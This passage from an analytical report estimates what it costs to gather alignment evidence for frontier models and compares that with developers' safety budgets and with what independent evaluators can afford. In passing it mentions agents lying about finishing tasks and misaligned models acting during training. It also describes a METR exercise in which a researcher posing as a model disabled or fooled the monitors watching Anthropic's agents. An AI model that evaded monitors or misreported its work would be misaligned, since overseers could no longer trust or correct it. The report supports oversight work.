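| Interpretability | $0.06 million | $3.55 million |
| Total | $13.8 million | $79.9 million |

New tasks make up 83% of the low total and 75% of the high one. A tester who budgets only for model use would therefore miss most of the bill. The tester can trade tasks against repeats, and survey statisticians have a formula for the cheapest number of runs per task:

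runs per task = √(cost of a task / cost of a run × (1 − ρ) / ρ)

Here the cost of a run includes reading its record, and ρ is the correlation between repeats. The formula gives about 13 runs per task in the high case, so ten is close enough, and about 32 in the low case. Running 239 tasks 32 times each would cut the combined cost of tasks, runs and reading from $13.6 million to about $10.1 million. The tester has to estimate ρ from a pilot first, because too low a guess makes the bound look stronger than it is.

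Some of these assumptions could easily be too optimistic. If readers could no longer rely on the agent's written reasoning and had to read 10% of each record, reading would cost $42 million in the high case instead of $4.2 million. The table also omits follow-up experiments and secure environments. On the other hand, Anthropic now charges $0.08 an hour to rent the environment in which an agent works, according to Sacra. For tasks that need no special machine, that would cut the environment cost of a 20-hour run from $30 to $1.60.

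To compare the bill with a yearly budget, the developer has to count all the models it tests in a year. Willison's posts record 13 Anthropic launches between February and November 2026, counting models released together as one launch. If every launch used the same tasks but needed its own runs, reading, red-teaming and interpretability, the year's bill would be $42 million in the low case and $318 million in the high case. This probably overstates the cost for the smaller models, which are cheaper to run.

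At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic spends about $39.5 billion a year on compute. If research still takes 60% of that, or about $23.7 billion, the evidence bill is 0.2% to 1.3% of research compute. If final training runs take a tenth of research compute, as they did at OpenAI in 2024, the bill is 1.8% to 13% of spending on those runs. For comparison, Anthropic estimated that all its safety work used about 6% of its research compute in one week of July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*.

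### The same bill a year later

Tests need longer tasks to keep up with the models. METR estimates that the time horizon doubles every 131 days for models since 2023, so tasks would have to become about seven times longer in a year (2^(365/131) ≈ 6.9). This figure depends heavily on the period chosen. METR's doubling time is 196 days for 2019 onwards, which means growth of 3.6 times a year, and 89 days for 2024 onwards, which means 17 times.

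A cost proportional to task length grows faster than a budget that quadruples each year if task length doubles in less than about 183 days. For a budget that triples each year, the limit is about 230 days. At METR's slowest estimate of task-length growth, such a cost would therefore outgrow OpenAI's compute spending but not Anthropic's. If task length doubled every 131 days, the cost would outgrow both.

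Models' abilities grow faster than the money spent on training them, partly because developers learn to get more from the same computing. In a video for investors that Willison transcribed, Anthropic describes "compute multipliers". With a fourfold multiplier, 100 units of computing can train a model that would previously have needed 400. The cost of gathering evidence rises with the model's abilities, so it can go up even in a year when the training budget doesn't.

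But some parts of the bill don't grow with task length. The table shows the high case for 13 launches with tasks seven times longer, at 280 hours each. Runs, human attempts and reading grow in proportion. Design and scoring take 350 hours per task instead of 125, and the search for shortcuts takes 130 instead of 30, roughly in line with the earlier comparison of short and long tasks. Red-teaming and interpretability stay the same.

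| | 2026 | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| New tasks | $60.1 million | $294.0 million |
| Runs, with repeats | $140.3 million | $982.3 million |
| Reading | $54.6 million | $382.2 million |
| Red-teaming | $16.4 million | $16.4 million |
| Interpretability | $46.2 million | $46.2 million |
| Total | $318 million | $1.72 billion |

The bill grows 5.4-fold, less than the tasks but more than either budget. Its share of research compute rises from 1.3% to 1.8% if the budget grows fourfold, to 2.4% if it grows threefold, and to 2.9% if it grows only 2.5-fold, as fast as the world's supply of new computing. These figures hold red-teaming constant, which probably understates the bill. The UK AI Security Institute once saw the time needed to break a model's safeguards rise about 40-fold between generations, and a rise of that size here would add about $640 million.

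The next table shows how the result depends on three other changes during the year.

| Change during the year | Bill a year later | Growth | Share of a threefold budget | Share of a fourfold budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.72 billion | 5.4 times | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| Runs get 1.8 times cheaper | $1.26 billion | 4.0 times | 1.8% | 1.3% |
| AI takes over 90% of reading, task design, scoring and shortcut checks | $1.29 billion | 4.1 times | 1.8% | 1.4% |
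| Cheaper runs and automated labour | $0.83 billion | 2.6 times | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| Bound tightened to 1 in 10,000, with no savings | $16.6 billion | 52 times | 23% | 18% |

The evidence for the fall in prices is an estimate in *Data Insights* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year while its computing power grew 2.6 times. Each unit of computing could therefore do about 1.8 times as much agent work. It is less clear whether developers pass this gain on to testers who need the newest model. Fable 5.2 costs 20% less per token than the version released in September. But according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), price cuts and discounts lowered Anthropic's third-quarter revenue by only about $600 million compared with the second quarter. That is about 3% of the revenue the company would otherwise have had. A developer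 testing its own model pays for the computing rather than the list price, so it should benefit from efficiency gains sooner than outside testers.

In this example, automated labour saves about as much as cheaper runs do, and together they keep the bill from outgrowing either budget. The saving from automation is also uncertain, since METR judged none of the evaluations that AI models designed for it in November good enough to use. The table leaves out the cost of running and checking the AI readers. It still includes the human attempts, because an AI can't show that a person could have finished the task honestly.

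The cost of a stricter bound would outweigh all of these savings. Even with cheaper runs and automated labour, a bound of 1 in 10,000 would cost $7.7 billion, or 8% to 11% of research compute. Bounds also have to tighten as use grows. If use grows tenfold, a developer that wants no more failures than last year has to show a failure rate ten times lower. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Nolan. Revenue is an imperfect measure of use, but this growth suggests that use could increase tenfold in a year.

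Whether the evidence bill outgrows the training budget therefore depends more on how the developer sets the bound than on the price of a run. If the bound stays at 1 in 1,000, ordinary gains in efficiency and automation could keep the bill at around 1% of research compute. If the bound tightens as use grows, the bill grows many times faster than the budget, and counting clean runs soon becomes an impractical way to support the claim.

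Projecting these figures much more than a year ahead makes little sense. After two years of sevenfold growth, each task would take a person 1,960 hours, about a full working year.

### What more money would not speed up

Even the $1.72 billion bill is small next to Anthropic's compute spending, but the skilled work behind it is harder to find than the money. In the high case for 2026, building the tasks takes about 494,000 hours, reading 546,000, red-teaming 109,000 and interpretability 42,000. At 1,800 hours a year each, that is work for about 660 people, rising to about 3,400 in 2027 without automation. Higher pay can draw experts away from other employers, but it can't quickly produce more people who can recognise deception in a long technical record. A budget should show hours by skill next to the dollars, and the tester should check whether people are available to work those hours.

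More computing is easier to buy, but it can cost extra. In the high case, one model needs 21,000 runs of 20 hours each, so the tester has to keep 1,250 runs going at once to finish in two weeks. Renting that capacity at short notice, at the 50% premium assumed earlier, raises the cost of the runs from $10.8 million to $16.2 million. A developer can afford this, and a tester can avoid the premium by reserving the capacity in advance.

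Paying more does not shorten a single long task. A person working 40 hours a week needs seven weeks for one attempt at a 280-hour task. An agent working at the speed in the earlier example needs nearly six days of continuous running. More machines allow more runs in parallel, but each run still takes nearly six days. Anthropic's 13 launches came about three weeks apart on average, so a tester who hired people only after seeing a model would still be waiting for their results when the next two models came out.

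The tester therefore has to commission tasks before the model exists and match them to the abilities it is expected to have. Suppose models can now finish 40-hour tasks, this time horizon doubles every 131 days, and new tasks take six months to build. By then the horizon will have grown about 2.6 times, so the tester should order tasks of about 105 hours. A tester who orders 40-hour tasks will pay for a suite that is too easy by the time it is finished. Ordering a range of lengths is sensible because the forecast may be too high or too low.

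Even with the full $79.9 million, an outside tester would need the developer's permission to keep 1,250 runs going at once, and access to the model's weights for the dictionary and the probe. Developers' own teams don't face this obstacle, but they compete with colleagues for computing and experts. For an outside tester, the order of work matters as much as the total cost. The tester should first agree with the developer on request limits, the length of the testing window and access to the weights, then hire people and build the tasks, and reserve computing once the dates are firm.

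## What AI developers spend on safety work

Anthropic estimates that safety research used about 6% of its research compute in the week of July 13 to 20, 2026. Comparing this figure with the cost of alignment evidence requires knowing what Anthropic counted as safety research, how much that compute cost, and how much of the money went to gathering evidence.

### What the 6% covers

According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, the estimate excludes computing for work that improves both a model's capability and its safety. It also excludes computing for safety classifiers, the models that screen for dangerous uses. Anthropic therefore calls the estimate conservative.

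The company adds that safety research usually needs less computing than training a frontier model, so safety's share of computing doesn't measure the whole effort. Suppose, as an invented example, that a developer spends 60% of its research budget on computing and 40% on staff. If safety takes 6% of the computing but 15% of the staff, it accounts for 9.6% of the budget. But some safety work does need a lot of computing. A probe needs only a few dollars' worth, while the test runs for a single model cost $10.8 million in the high case priced in the previous section.

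One week may also be unrepresentative. If safety jobs use the same amount of compute every week, but a large training run increases total research compute by a third in one week, the safety share for that week drops from 6% to 4.5%.

Anthropic published a second figure, 12%, and press accounts disagree about what it measures. IT之家 describes it as the share of computing for AI-driven research that went to safety. EconoTimes describes it as the share of all research computing that went to AI-driven research, which would not measure safety work. IT之家's reading seems somewhat more likely, because its account is fuller and appeared within a day of Anthropic's announcement. But EconoTimes also reports that Anthropic discussed limiting the computing available to AI research agents, and the agents' current share would be a natural starting point for such a limit. The 6% figure is safer to use because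 both accounts agree on it.

Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. If IT之家 is right that safety makes up a larger share of AI-led research, the overall share could rise as AI takes over more of the work, even without a decision to spend more on safety.

The 6% is Anthropic's own estimate. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company as calling computing "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. An auditor can check how many GPU-hours a job used more easily than how hard a team worked. Anthropic plans to have the independent evaluators it hosts monitor such figures. It published its methods partly so that other developers could take the same measurements, but IT之家 reports that comparisons between companies still lack a common method and independent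 checks. A percentage from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or SpaceXAI would therefore be hard to compare with Anthropic's unless that developer also explained what it had counted.

Broader statements are even harder to compare. Anthropic's chief executive wrote that the company had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI's risks (Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). Those efforts include informing the public and arguing for regulation, which use very little computing. The statement is compatible with a 6% share of research compute, but checking it would require figures for staff and salaries.

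### What 6% would pay for

A percentage of research compute becomes a dollar figure in three steps.

1. *Find total compute spending.* For the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's came to almost $10 billion, according to Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.
2. *Take out the computing that serves customers.* If half of the total was research compute, that leaves $5 billion.
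3. *Apply the safety share.* 6% of $5 billion is $300 million for the quarter, or $1.2 billion a year.

Step 2 assumes that research takes half of the total. Safety research would come to $240 million a quarter if that share were 40%, and $360 million if it were 60%. Anthropic's securities filing and its amendments are the places to look for the actual split. A common error is to skip step 2 and take 6% of the whole $10 billion, which doubles the result.

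Only part of the $300 million pays for alignment evidence. Safety research also includes developing better training methods, building monitoring systems and studying how models work in general. This work may make future models safer without showing whether the current one behaves as intended. If a fifth of the computing for safety research went to gathering evidence, that would be $60 million a quarter. The real fraction could also be a half or a twentieth, since it can't be worked out from the 6% figure.

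A constant share of research compute grows in dollars at the same rate as research compute. The table compares 6% of research compute with the high-case cost of test runs for 13 launches. It leaves out the costs of building tasks and reading records, which are mostly labour. As in the previous section, the tasks become seven times longer in a year.

| | 2026 | A year later, research compute triples | A year later, research compute quadruples |
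|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research at 6% | $1.2 billion | $3.6 billion | $4.8 billion |
| Runs for a bound of 1 in 1,000 | $0.14 billion | $0.98 billion | $0.98 billion |
| Runs as a share of safety compute | 12% | 27% | 20% |
| Runs for a bound of 1 in 10,000 | $1.4 billion | $9.8 billion | $9.8 billion |

At the looser bound, the runs take up a larger part of the safety share each year, but the amount left for other safety work still grows. At the tighter bound, the runs would need more computing than all safety research receives even in 2026, and two to three times as much a year later. A developer that promises to hold the safety share constant would therefore have enough computing to support some safety claims but far too little for others.

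### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team to work on aligning AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. The team's leaders, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever and researcher Jan Leike, both left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and never gave it close to 20%.

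OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing it had secured by mid-2023. That amount was fixed, so even if OpenAI had kept the promise, alignment's share would have shrunk as the company's total computing grew. If a company's computing triples every year, 20% of the original amount is 6.7% of the total after one year, 2.2% after two and 0.7% after three. Anthropic's 6% is a share of its research computing in 2026, so it could represent far more computing than OpenAI's 20%.

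Anyone judging a pledge of this kind should ask what the percentage applies to, whether that base grows, over what period the company will deliver the compute, and who will check. The simplest check is the number of GPU-hours delivered each quarter, which would have exposed a shortfall long before the team's leaders left.

### Counting people and papers

Outsiders can estimate how many people work on safety from staff lists, profiles and job titles. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) roughly estimated in March that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. A large airliner holds about 300 people. The high-case evidence programme in the previous section would need about 660 people for a single developer.

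The comparison suggests a shortage of staff, but it is rough. An engineer who builds a company's monitoring system may not have "safety" in their job title, and someone with that title may work on filters for offensive text. Contractors who write test tasks may not appear on staff lists. A head count also becomes less informative as AI does more of the research, because ten people directing AI agents may get more done than a hundred people did two years earlier. A better measure would be the hours a developer's staff and contractors spent gathering evidence about each model, which the developer could publish.

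Publications are easier to count than staff. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke (2026) collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index. An AI model estimated from the titles alone the probability that each item was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke then classed each item as safety research or not, and fitted a curve for each company to show how its safety share changed over time.

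The share of publications about safety rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell clearly at Anthropic. Finke called the fall at Anthropic the biggest surprise, but did not conclude that the company was doing less safety research. The teams that build its products may have started to publish more. The count also treats a short blog post and a year-long research project as equal.

When Finke's analysis appeared on a discussion forum, readers raised two further objections. One pointed out that the count had missed many of Anthropic's safety articles, which appear only on a separate alignment site. The more serious objection is that companies rarely publish research that makes their best models more capable, so safety's share of their published research is a poor guide to its share of all their research. Google DeepMind also publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to its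 main language models, which lowers its safety share.

Suppose a company has 10 safety projects and 90 capability projects, and publishes 8 safety papers and 12 capability papers, one per project. Safety then makes up 40% of its publications but 10% of its projects. If the company becomes more secretive and publishes only 4 of the capability projects, safety's share of publications rises to 67%, although the company's research has not changed. Finke had expected successful capability research to become public after about six months, but the reader who raised the objection replied that frontier developers rarely share it at all. Unless that changes, paper counts are a poor basis for judging a safety budget, and a rising safety share may only reflect greater secrecy.

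### Proposals for a minimum share

Some researchers want governments to require AI companies to use a minimum share of their computing for safety research. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes one such rule as part of a plan to slow AI development. Companies would have to use about 70% of their computing to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research, which would leave 5% for making models more capable. The safety minimum would start lower, at around 5%, so that little would be lost if companies used all of it for capability work instead. Regulators would raise it once the rules seemed to be producing more safety progress than capability progress. Companies could also meet the requirement by donating computing to safety nonprofits.

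These percentages apply to all of a company's computing, whereas Anthropic's 6% applies only to research. If half of Anthropic's computing goes to research, the 6% amounts to 3% of the total. A 5% minimum would require $500 million a quarter instead of $300 million, and a 25% minimum would require $2.5 billion. The $2.5 billion could pay for the runs needed to establish a bound of 1 in 10,000, but the company would still need people to build the tasks and read the records.

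One argument for making the minimum compulsory is that a company that moves computing into safety on its own loses ground to its rivals. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's filing to mean that it will accept outside evaluators even if its rivals do not, but that measures to slow the frontier must apply across the industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, sets out five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. A minimum share is not among them, though several would require companies to gather more evidence without specifying how much they must spend.

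Devoting a larger share of computing to safety also means taking it from another use. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its computing among customers, capability research and safety research. Unlike taking computing from customers, taking it from capability research delays new capabilities, which gives safety researchers more time before each one arrives but makes customers wait longer for better models. In the model, taking computing from capability research sacrifices less than taking it from customers when finishing the frontier adds little to what customers receive, and more when it adds a lot.

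Gan's main calculation starts from a 75% chance of catastrophe if development continues at full speed. Moving computing from customers to safety research, and moving more of it early on, cuts that to 51%. If the initial chance is 25%, it drops to 14%. These results depend on assumptions about how quickly computing produces useful safety knowledge, so they are better for comparing policies than for predicting risk. Gan also found that a regulator loses little by fixing a constant share of computing for safety research before knowing which methods will work, unless that research also advances capability, which much real safety research does.

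AI Futures Project itself sees a minimum share as an imperfect substitute for limiting risk directly. Ideally, it says, independent assessors would estimate the risk from each company over a coming period, and the government would cap that risk. A company could stay under the cap by using a safer but less efficient kind of model, which would not count towards a minimum share. But risk estimates are subjective, and companies would press the assessors for favourable ones. GPU-hours spent on safety are easier to verify, if everyone agrees on which jobs count.

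### Which jobs count as safety

A developer required to spend a minimum share of its research budget on safety can meet the requirement by relabeling existing work. Some work has more than one purpose. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably, for example, makes it both safer and more useful to customers. Suppose a company spends $300 million of a $5 billion research budget on purely safety work and another $500 million on mixed work. If it counts the mixed work as safety, its reported share rises from 6% to 16% without any change in the work.

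Dean and Larsen propose to prevent this by counting all mixed work as capability research. Their example disclosure, which uses made-up figures, divides a company's computing into 64% for research that advances capabilities, 4% for other research, 4% for safeguard classifiers, 19% for serving customers, 2% for serving customers in ways that also feed into training, and 7% idle. The share such a company spends on safety depends on how safety work is defined.

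| What counts as safety | Share |
|---|---|
| The other research, as a share of all computing | 4% |
| The other research, as a share of research compute | 5.9% |
| The same plus the classifiers, added to both sides | 11.1% |
| The other research plus a tenth of the capability research, relabelled | 15.3% |

Even the first two rows may be too high, because research that doesn't advance capabilities is not always about safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would also exempt some narrow product development from the capability total. They want a definition that experts would usually agree on and that would still work if companies relabeled their projects to evade it. When in doubt, they would rather count harmless work as capability research than let companies speed up development under another name. If the line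 proves too hard to draw, they suggest removing the exemption for safety research.

A strict rule about what counts as safety work makes it harder to cheat but can discourage useful work. If testers find that an agent lies about finishing its tasks, the obvious next step is to train it not to. Because that training would also make the agent more useful, it might count as capability research under a strict rule. A developer required to spend a minimum share on safety would then get credit for finding the fault but not for fixing it.

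AI Futures Project would rely on publication instead. A company would have to publish the results of all jobs run on its safety share of computing and, with some exceptions, the code. If it used that computing to make its models more capable, it would pay the whole cost and its competitors would share the benefit. However, companies may keep their production code out of safety experiments to avoid revealing it, which makes the experiments less relevant to the models people use. Publication is an even bigger problem for alignment evidence, because later models can learn published test tasks in training. The proposal lets researchers ask auditors for permission to withhold material, and test tasks would be a good candidate.

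Auditors would still have to check the labels. Dean and Larsen suggest a disclosure every two weeks, with descriptions of perhaps 30 projects outside the capability category, drawn at random in proportion to the computing they used. If all 30 were correctly labelled, auditors could be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that less than about 10% of the computing outside that category was mislabelled. Reducing that figure to 1% would take about 300 projects. If auditors checked only one project per disclosure, they would need over a year to get the same assurance as from checking 30 at once, and the company's practices would have to stay the same throughout.

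The checks also have to cover more than the category. Dean and Larsen warn that a company could do capability work on computing outside the disclosure. If the company with the $5 billion budget moved $1 billion of such work to an outside supplier, its safety share would rise from 6% to 7.5%. They consider their basic method too weak for companies with a strong motive to cheat, but think extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all computing, the error is larger than the 4% for other research in their example. The audit could then confirm a large shift away from capability work without establishing whether the company spent anything on safety.

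Dean and Larsen's log would list the code, data and GPU-hours behind each research job, and the model and tokens behind each internal use of AI. A company could also use these records to add up the jobs that tested a particular model's behaviour and publish the total separately. Auditors would find that total easier to check than a general safety share, because each job should have a named model, a set of test tasks and a record of the results.

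## What safety institutes and independent evaluators can spend

A developer's alignment test results are more credible if someone outside the company has checked them. Government bodies do some of this checking, including AISI in the UK, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the European Union's AI Office. Independent evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research do much of the rest. Both groups' budgets are tiny compared with a frontier developer's. A small budget alone doesn't prevent them from checking a claim, because a check costs far less than training a model. They have difficulty when the cost of checking grows faster than their budgets, or when the developer won't give them the access they need.

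### Budgets next to a developer's

Governments' first commitments were small. In 2023, the UK put an initial £100 million into the taskforce that became AISI. Congress set aside up to $10 million for CAISI's predecessor in the 2024 fiscal year. At its rate in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spends that much on compute in a little over two hours. In 2024, the European Commission planned for more than 140 staff at the AI Office.

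Founding sums like these give a sense of scale but don't show growth. Measuring growth requires two yearly budgets that cover the same things. An institute's total may include grants to university researchers, which pay for none of its own tests, and may leave out computing that another part of government provides for free. Staff numbers also need careful reading, since many of the AI Office's staff enforce rules or promote AI and never test a model.

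METR's own reports give a rough idea of what an independent evaluator needs. In *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025), METR told donors that each of its three main programmes could make good use of about $5 million in 2026, or $15 million in total. This was a fundraising appeal, and METR may have raised more or less. *Progress Report December* (2026) describes heavy investment in hiring. By June, according to *Progress Report March* (2026), donations had paid for new researchers, an experienced chief operating officer and full-time jobs for some contractors. The reports show that METR grew in 2026, but they give no headcount or yearly total, so its growth rate is unknown. For comparison, compute spending was growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI (You).

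The $15 million would barely cover the low-case cost given earlier for one flagship model ($13.8 million), and would cover less than a fifth of the high-case cost. METR has also published fewer evaluations of single models. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, also from METR, lists nine such reports from 2025 and only two from 2026, a year in which Anthropic alone had 13 launches by November. METR moved effort to assessing whole companies, which it considers more promising than assessing one model at release, so the drop doesn't mean that it did less work.

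Adding up these organisations' budgets would overstate what they can do, because they share some people and tools. METR is a partner of AISI and gives technical help to the European AI Office. At least one government unit uses Hawk, the software METR built to run evaluations on a large scale.

### Why a check can be cheap

A safety institute needs enough money to check whether a developer's evidence is sound, and it can do much of this by checking a random sample. Its budget doesn't need to match the developer's training budget because it doesn't train models.

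In the high case, the developer ran 21,000 tests of 40-hour tasks to support a bound of 1 in 1,000. An institute could pick 300 of the developer's tasks at random, run each once and have people read 1% of each new record. If it found no misbehaviour, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate. That is ten times looser than the developer's bound, but the repeat tests would expose a common fault that the developer's set-up or grading had hidden. The table uses the high-case prices and, for the following year, tasks seven times longer.

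| | 2026 | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | $133,200 | $932,400 |
| Test environment and grading | $21,000 | $147,000 |
| Reading | $60,000 | $420,000 |
| Total for one model | $214,200 | $1.5 million |
| Total for 13 launches | $2.8 million | $19.5 million |

The check costs about 0.3% of the developer's $79.9 million bill for the model. An organisation with $15 million a year could afford to check every Anthropic launch in 2026, but in 2027 the same checks would cost more than its whole budget.

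This is why growth matters more than size. The institute could check all 13 launches in the first year but only two in the second, even if its $2.8 million budget rose by 20%, which would be generous for a public body. Its budget would also shrink relative to the developer's, but that comparison is less informative because nobody pays for checks in proportion to training costs. Cheaper computing would slow the growth in the first two rows of the table, but it wouldn't affect the cost of reading unless AI did some of that too.

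The calculation assumes that the developer shares its tasks. If the institute had to build 300 itself at the high-case price of $28,640 each, it would need another $8.6 million per set. But if it uses only the developer's tasks, its tests will have the same gaps, so it makes sense to build a few dozen and borrow the rest.

Some valuable checks need hardly any computing. METR describes an exercise in which a researcher worked inside Anthropic for some weeks, acting in place of a model, and with modest effort disabled or fooled the software that monitors the company's AI agents. METR thought current models would find this very hard, because monitors that could also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the attempt almost immediately. At $150 an hour, a month of one person's time costs $24,000. METR and Redwood Research also spent three weeks on a similar exercise at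 OpenAI and found vulnerabilities, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this.

### Days instead of weeks

Testers told Axios in July 2026 that accurate tests of a model's security skills were becoming too expensive as they used more computing power. The same testers said they had days instead of weeks to do their work and had to share one connection.

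The effects of a short window and a shared connection multiply. Suppose four organisations share a connection that allows 48 runs at once, so each gets 12, and a run lasts 20 hours. Each organisation can complete 300 runs in three weeks, enough to report a bound of 1%, but only 72 in five days, enough for a bound of about 4% at best. More money wouldn't change either figure. The four could pool their runs and report a joint bound, but only if they agreed on the tasks and grading beforehand.

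Cost also stops some testers before they ask for access. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, safety institutes, academic groups and journalists trying to evaluate frontier agents now reach their budget limits before technical ones. Comparing six models on PaperBench, with three repeats each, would cost over $150,000. Because many groups can't afford the full test, OpenAI made a cheaper version that doesn't run the code. Institutes' budgets differ widely, however. The same article notes that AISI has run agents for millions of steps to study how more compute affects them, which few universities could do.

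Lawrence Chan attributed the short windows, limited connections and unaffordable tests to the fact that developers give access voluntarily, so testers "have to stay on their good side". That seems right for the windows and connections, which a developer could change in a day, but it is only partly right for the cost of tests. Free tokens would help, but someone would still have to build longer tasks and read longer records.

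A longer window before release might also come too late. Marius Hobbhahn, the chief executive of Apollo Research, argues that public release is no longer the most important barrier, since a capable misaligned model could do harm during training or internal testing. Some evaluators therefore want to test models during training. This would cost more, because a model changes as it trains and would need repeated checks. Running the $214,200 check at five stages of training would cost about $1.07 million, although the tester could use the same tasks each time.

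### What free access is worth

METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and tokens. This support doesn't appear in a budget, and it can be worth more than the cash that does. In the 300-run check, each run costs $514 at list price: $444 for tokens, $30 for the test environment and $40 for grading. If the developer provides the tokens, the tester pays only $70 per run. An evaluator with $1 million set aside for runs could then afford about 14,300 instead of 1,950.

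The saving on the whole check is smaller, because people still have to read the records. Free tokens cut the total from $214,200 to $81,000, and reading then accounts for three-quarters of the remaining cost. An evaluator with unlimited free tokens will usually have too few people to read the records.

Free tokens also can't pay salaries, and they can rarely be used to test a competitor's model. A sound budget therefore lists cash and free tokens separately and shows which tests depend on which developer. A common error is to count free tokens as income at list price, as if the evaluator could spend them on anything. The evaluator should also keep enough cash to finish a test if the developer withdraws its support, up to $133,200 per model in this example.

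METR worked in partnership with the developers on 12 of the 15 evaluations on its list. The other three took place without the developer's involvement and covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers that publish their models' weights. Nobody can shorten the testing window for such a model or cap the number of requests, but the evaluator has to pay for all the computing and gets no internal records or answers from staff.

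### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic is one of the best examples of what deep access makes possible. It measured the pace of progress rather than alignment, but that pace determines how soon alignment tests go out of date.

According to Bot Mutiny, the work ran from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. That is about 1,100 hours, or $165,000 at $150 an hour. Anthropic spends that much on compute in a little over two minutes. METR took no payment and used free tokens from Anthropic, mainly to analyse data.

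With that small effort, METR interviewed about 15 employees and saw internal figures on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that the data included employee surveys and results for unreleased models, but that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that Anthropic could refuse individual requests and that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models.

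Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. The benchmark scores alone gave a factor of 1.9, but other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9.

An outsider with $10 million and no inside access could have run every released Claude model on every public benchmark, but would still have lacked several things that shaped METR's conclusion.

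- *Scores for unreleased models.* These made a lasting change of pace look more plausible than a single jump.
- *Dates of internal use.* METR learned when each model became available to most employees, so it could place models that never reached the public on the same timeline as those that did.
- *The private risk report.* Anthropic told the public in August that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of 2. The private version put the central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. From one of the indicators in it, METR calculated 1.97.
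- *Explanations from staff.* In informal polls, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, partly because faster individual work doesn't make the company's models improve at the same rate.

With this material, METR could judge that the public report had understated the acceleration overall, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. No amount of outside testing would have revealed the differences between the two versions of the report.

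METR could publish its conclusions but little of the evidence for them. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic was allowed to remove any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redactions included intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR was allowed to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up.

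McCandlish's reason is plausible, since a description of what makes research faster would help anyone trying to speed up their own. The reason also suits the company, and readers can't tell how much of the removed text it applies to. In METR's exercise with four developers in February and March, the companies redacted almost nothing else that mattered to the conclusions. Deep access may therefore produce less public evidence on the subjects that developers consider most valuable.

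The redactions also make disagreements hard to settle. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to give its faster researchers more computing for experiments. The argument uses a model in which

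software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

so doubling research compute alone raises progress by about 37%. An outsider can write down this formula for free. Testing it requires Anthropic's records of how much computing its experiments used.

Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety, partway through and before METR had reached any conclusion. So although METR spent eleven weeks with the company's data, no outside party has confirmed Anthropic's estimate that safety research used 6% of its research compute.

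### Who might pay

Developers have the most money and can pay immediately, but they can also choose an evaluator who is easy to work with. METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by refusing payment, but others remain. It acknowledges that it could lose future access if it criticises redactions. One member of METR's team at Anthropic had discussed a job with the company and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Anthropic plans to host evaluators from several organisations, which should make it harder to drop one quietly, but the company would still decide whom to invite.

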